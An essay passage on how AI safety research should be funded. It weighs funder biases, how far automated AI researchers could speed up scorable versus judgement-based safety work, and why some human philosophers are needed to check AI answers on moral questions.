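Outside funders have biases too. They may prefer grantees who share their beliefs, or renew grants only for researchers who produce visible results. Replacing a company's judgement with that of one large foundation could simply change which problems people ignore. Several funders with different views of AI would be safer, especially if some would back a project for five years without publications. But they would still need a way to stop funding a bad idea, and for philosophical work there may be no better method than asking people who disagree with one another to read it closely.

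### If AI does safety research

AI systems that do safety research could make much of this advice outdated. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated researchers, but it dealt with failures that can be scored. An agent can try thousands of ways to reduce such a failure and keep the ones that work. It can't do this for moral uncertainty, because it couldn't use a score to identify the best answer.

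Automation may therefore leave people with the parts of safety research that depend on judgement. If 70% of the work on a safety problem is scorable and AI does that part 100 times as fast, the whole project goes only a little over three times as fast, because people still do the other 30%. If judgement makes up 90% of the work, the project goes only about 11% faster.

Ammann expects a similar change in mathematical safety research. If AI agents write both a program and a proof that it meets a specification, a small piece of trusted software can check the proof. People still have to examine the specification and the assumptions behind it. In the earlier hospital example, a proof could show that the AI always gives the scarce drug to the patients with the most years of life to gain, but not that this is the right rule. ARIA is also funding research on how the people affected could help choose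 such rules.

Critch called it "a terrible idea" to hand AI the questions about how a society should make decisions, because people who haven't worked on them won't be able to tell whether an AI's answers are reasonable. This is a strong reason to keep some human philosophers at work even if AI becomes better at philosophy than they are. The work doesn't need thousands of philosophers, but they need to start early, since a person may need ten years to become good enough to check the answers.

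Cheap automated research would make crowding out worse for funders on problems where progress can be scored. A company with a million agents might do in a week what a university group planned to do in three years. Outsiders could use agents too, if somebody paid for the computing. A foundation might then do best by paying for agents to study scorable problems that companies have no reason to solve, such as whether chatbots weaken their users' skills, and by paying people to work on questions that have no score.
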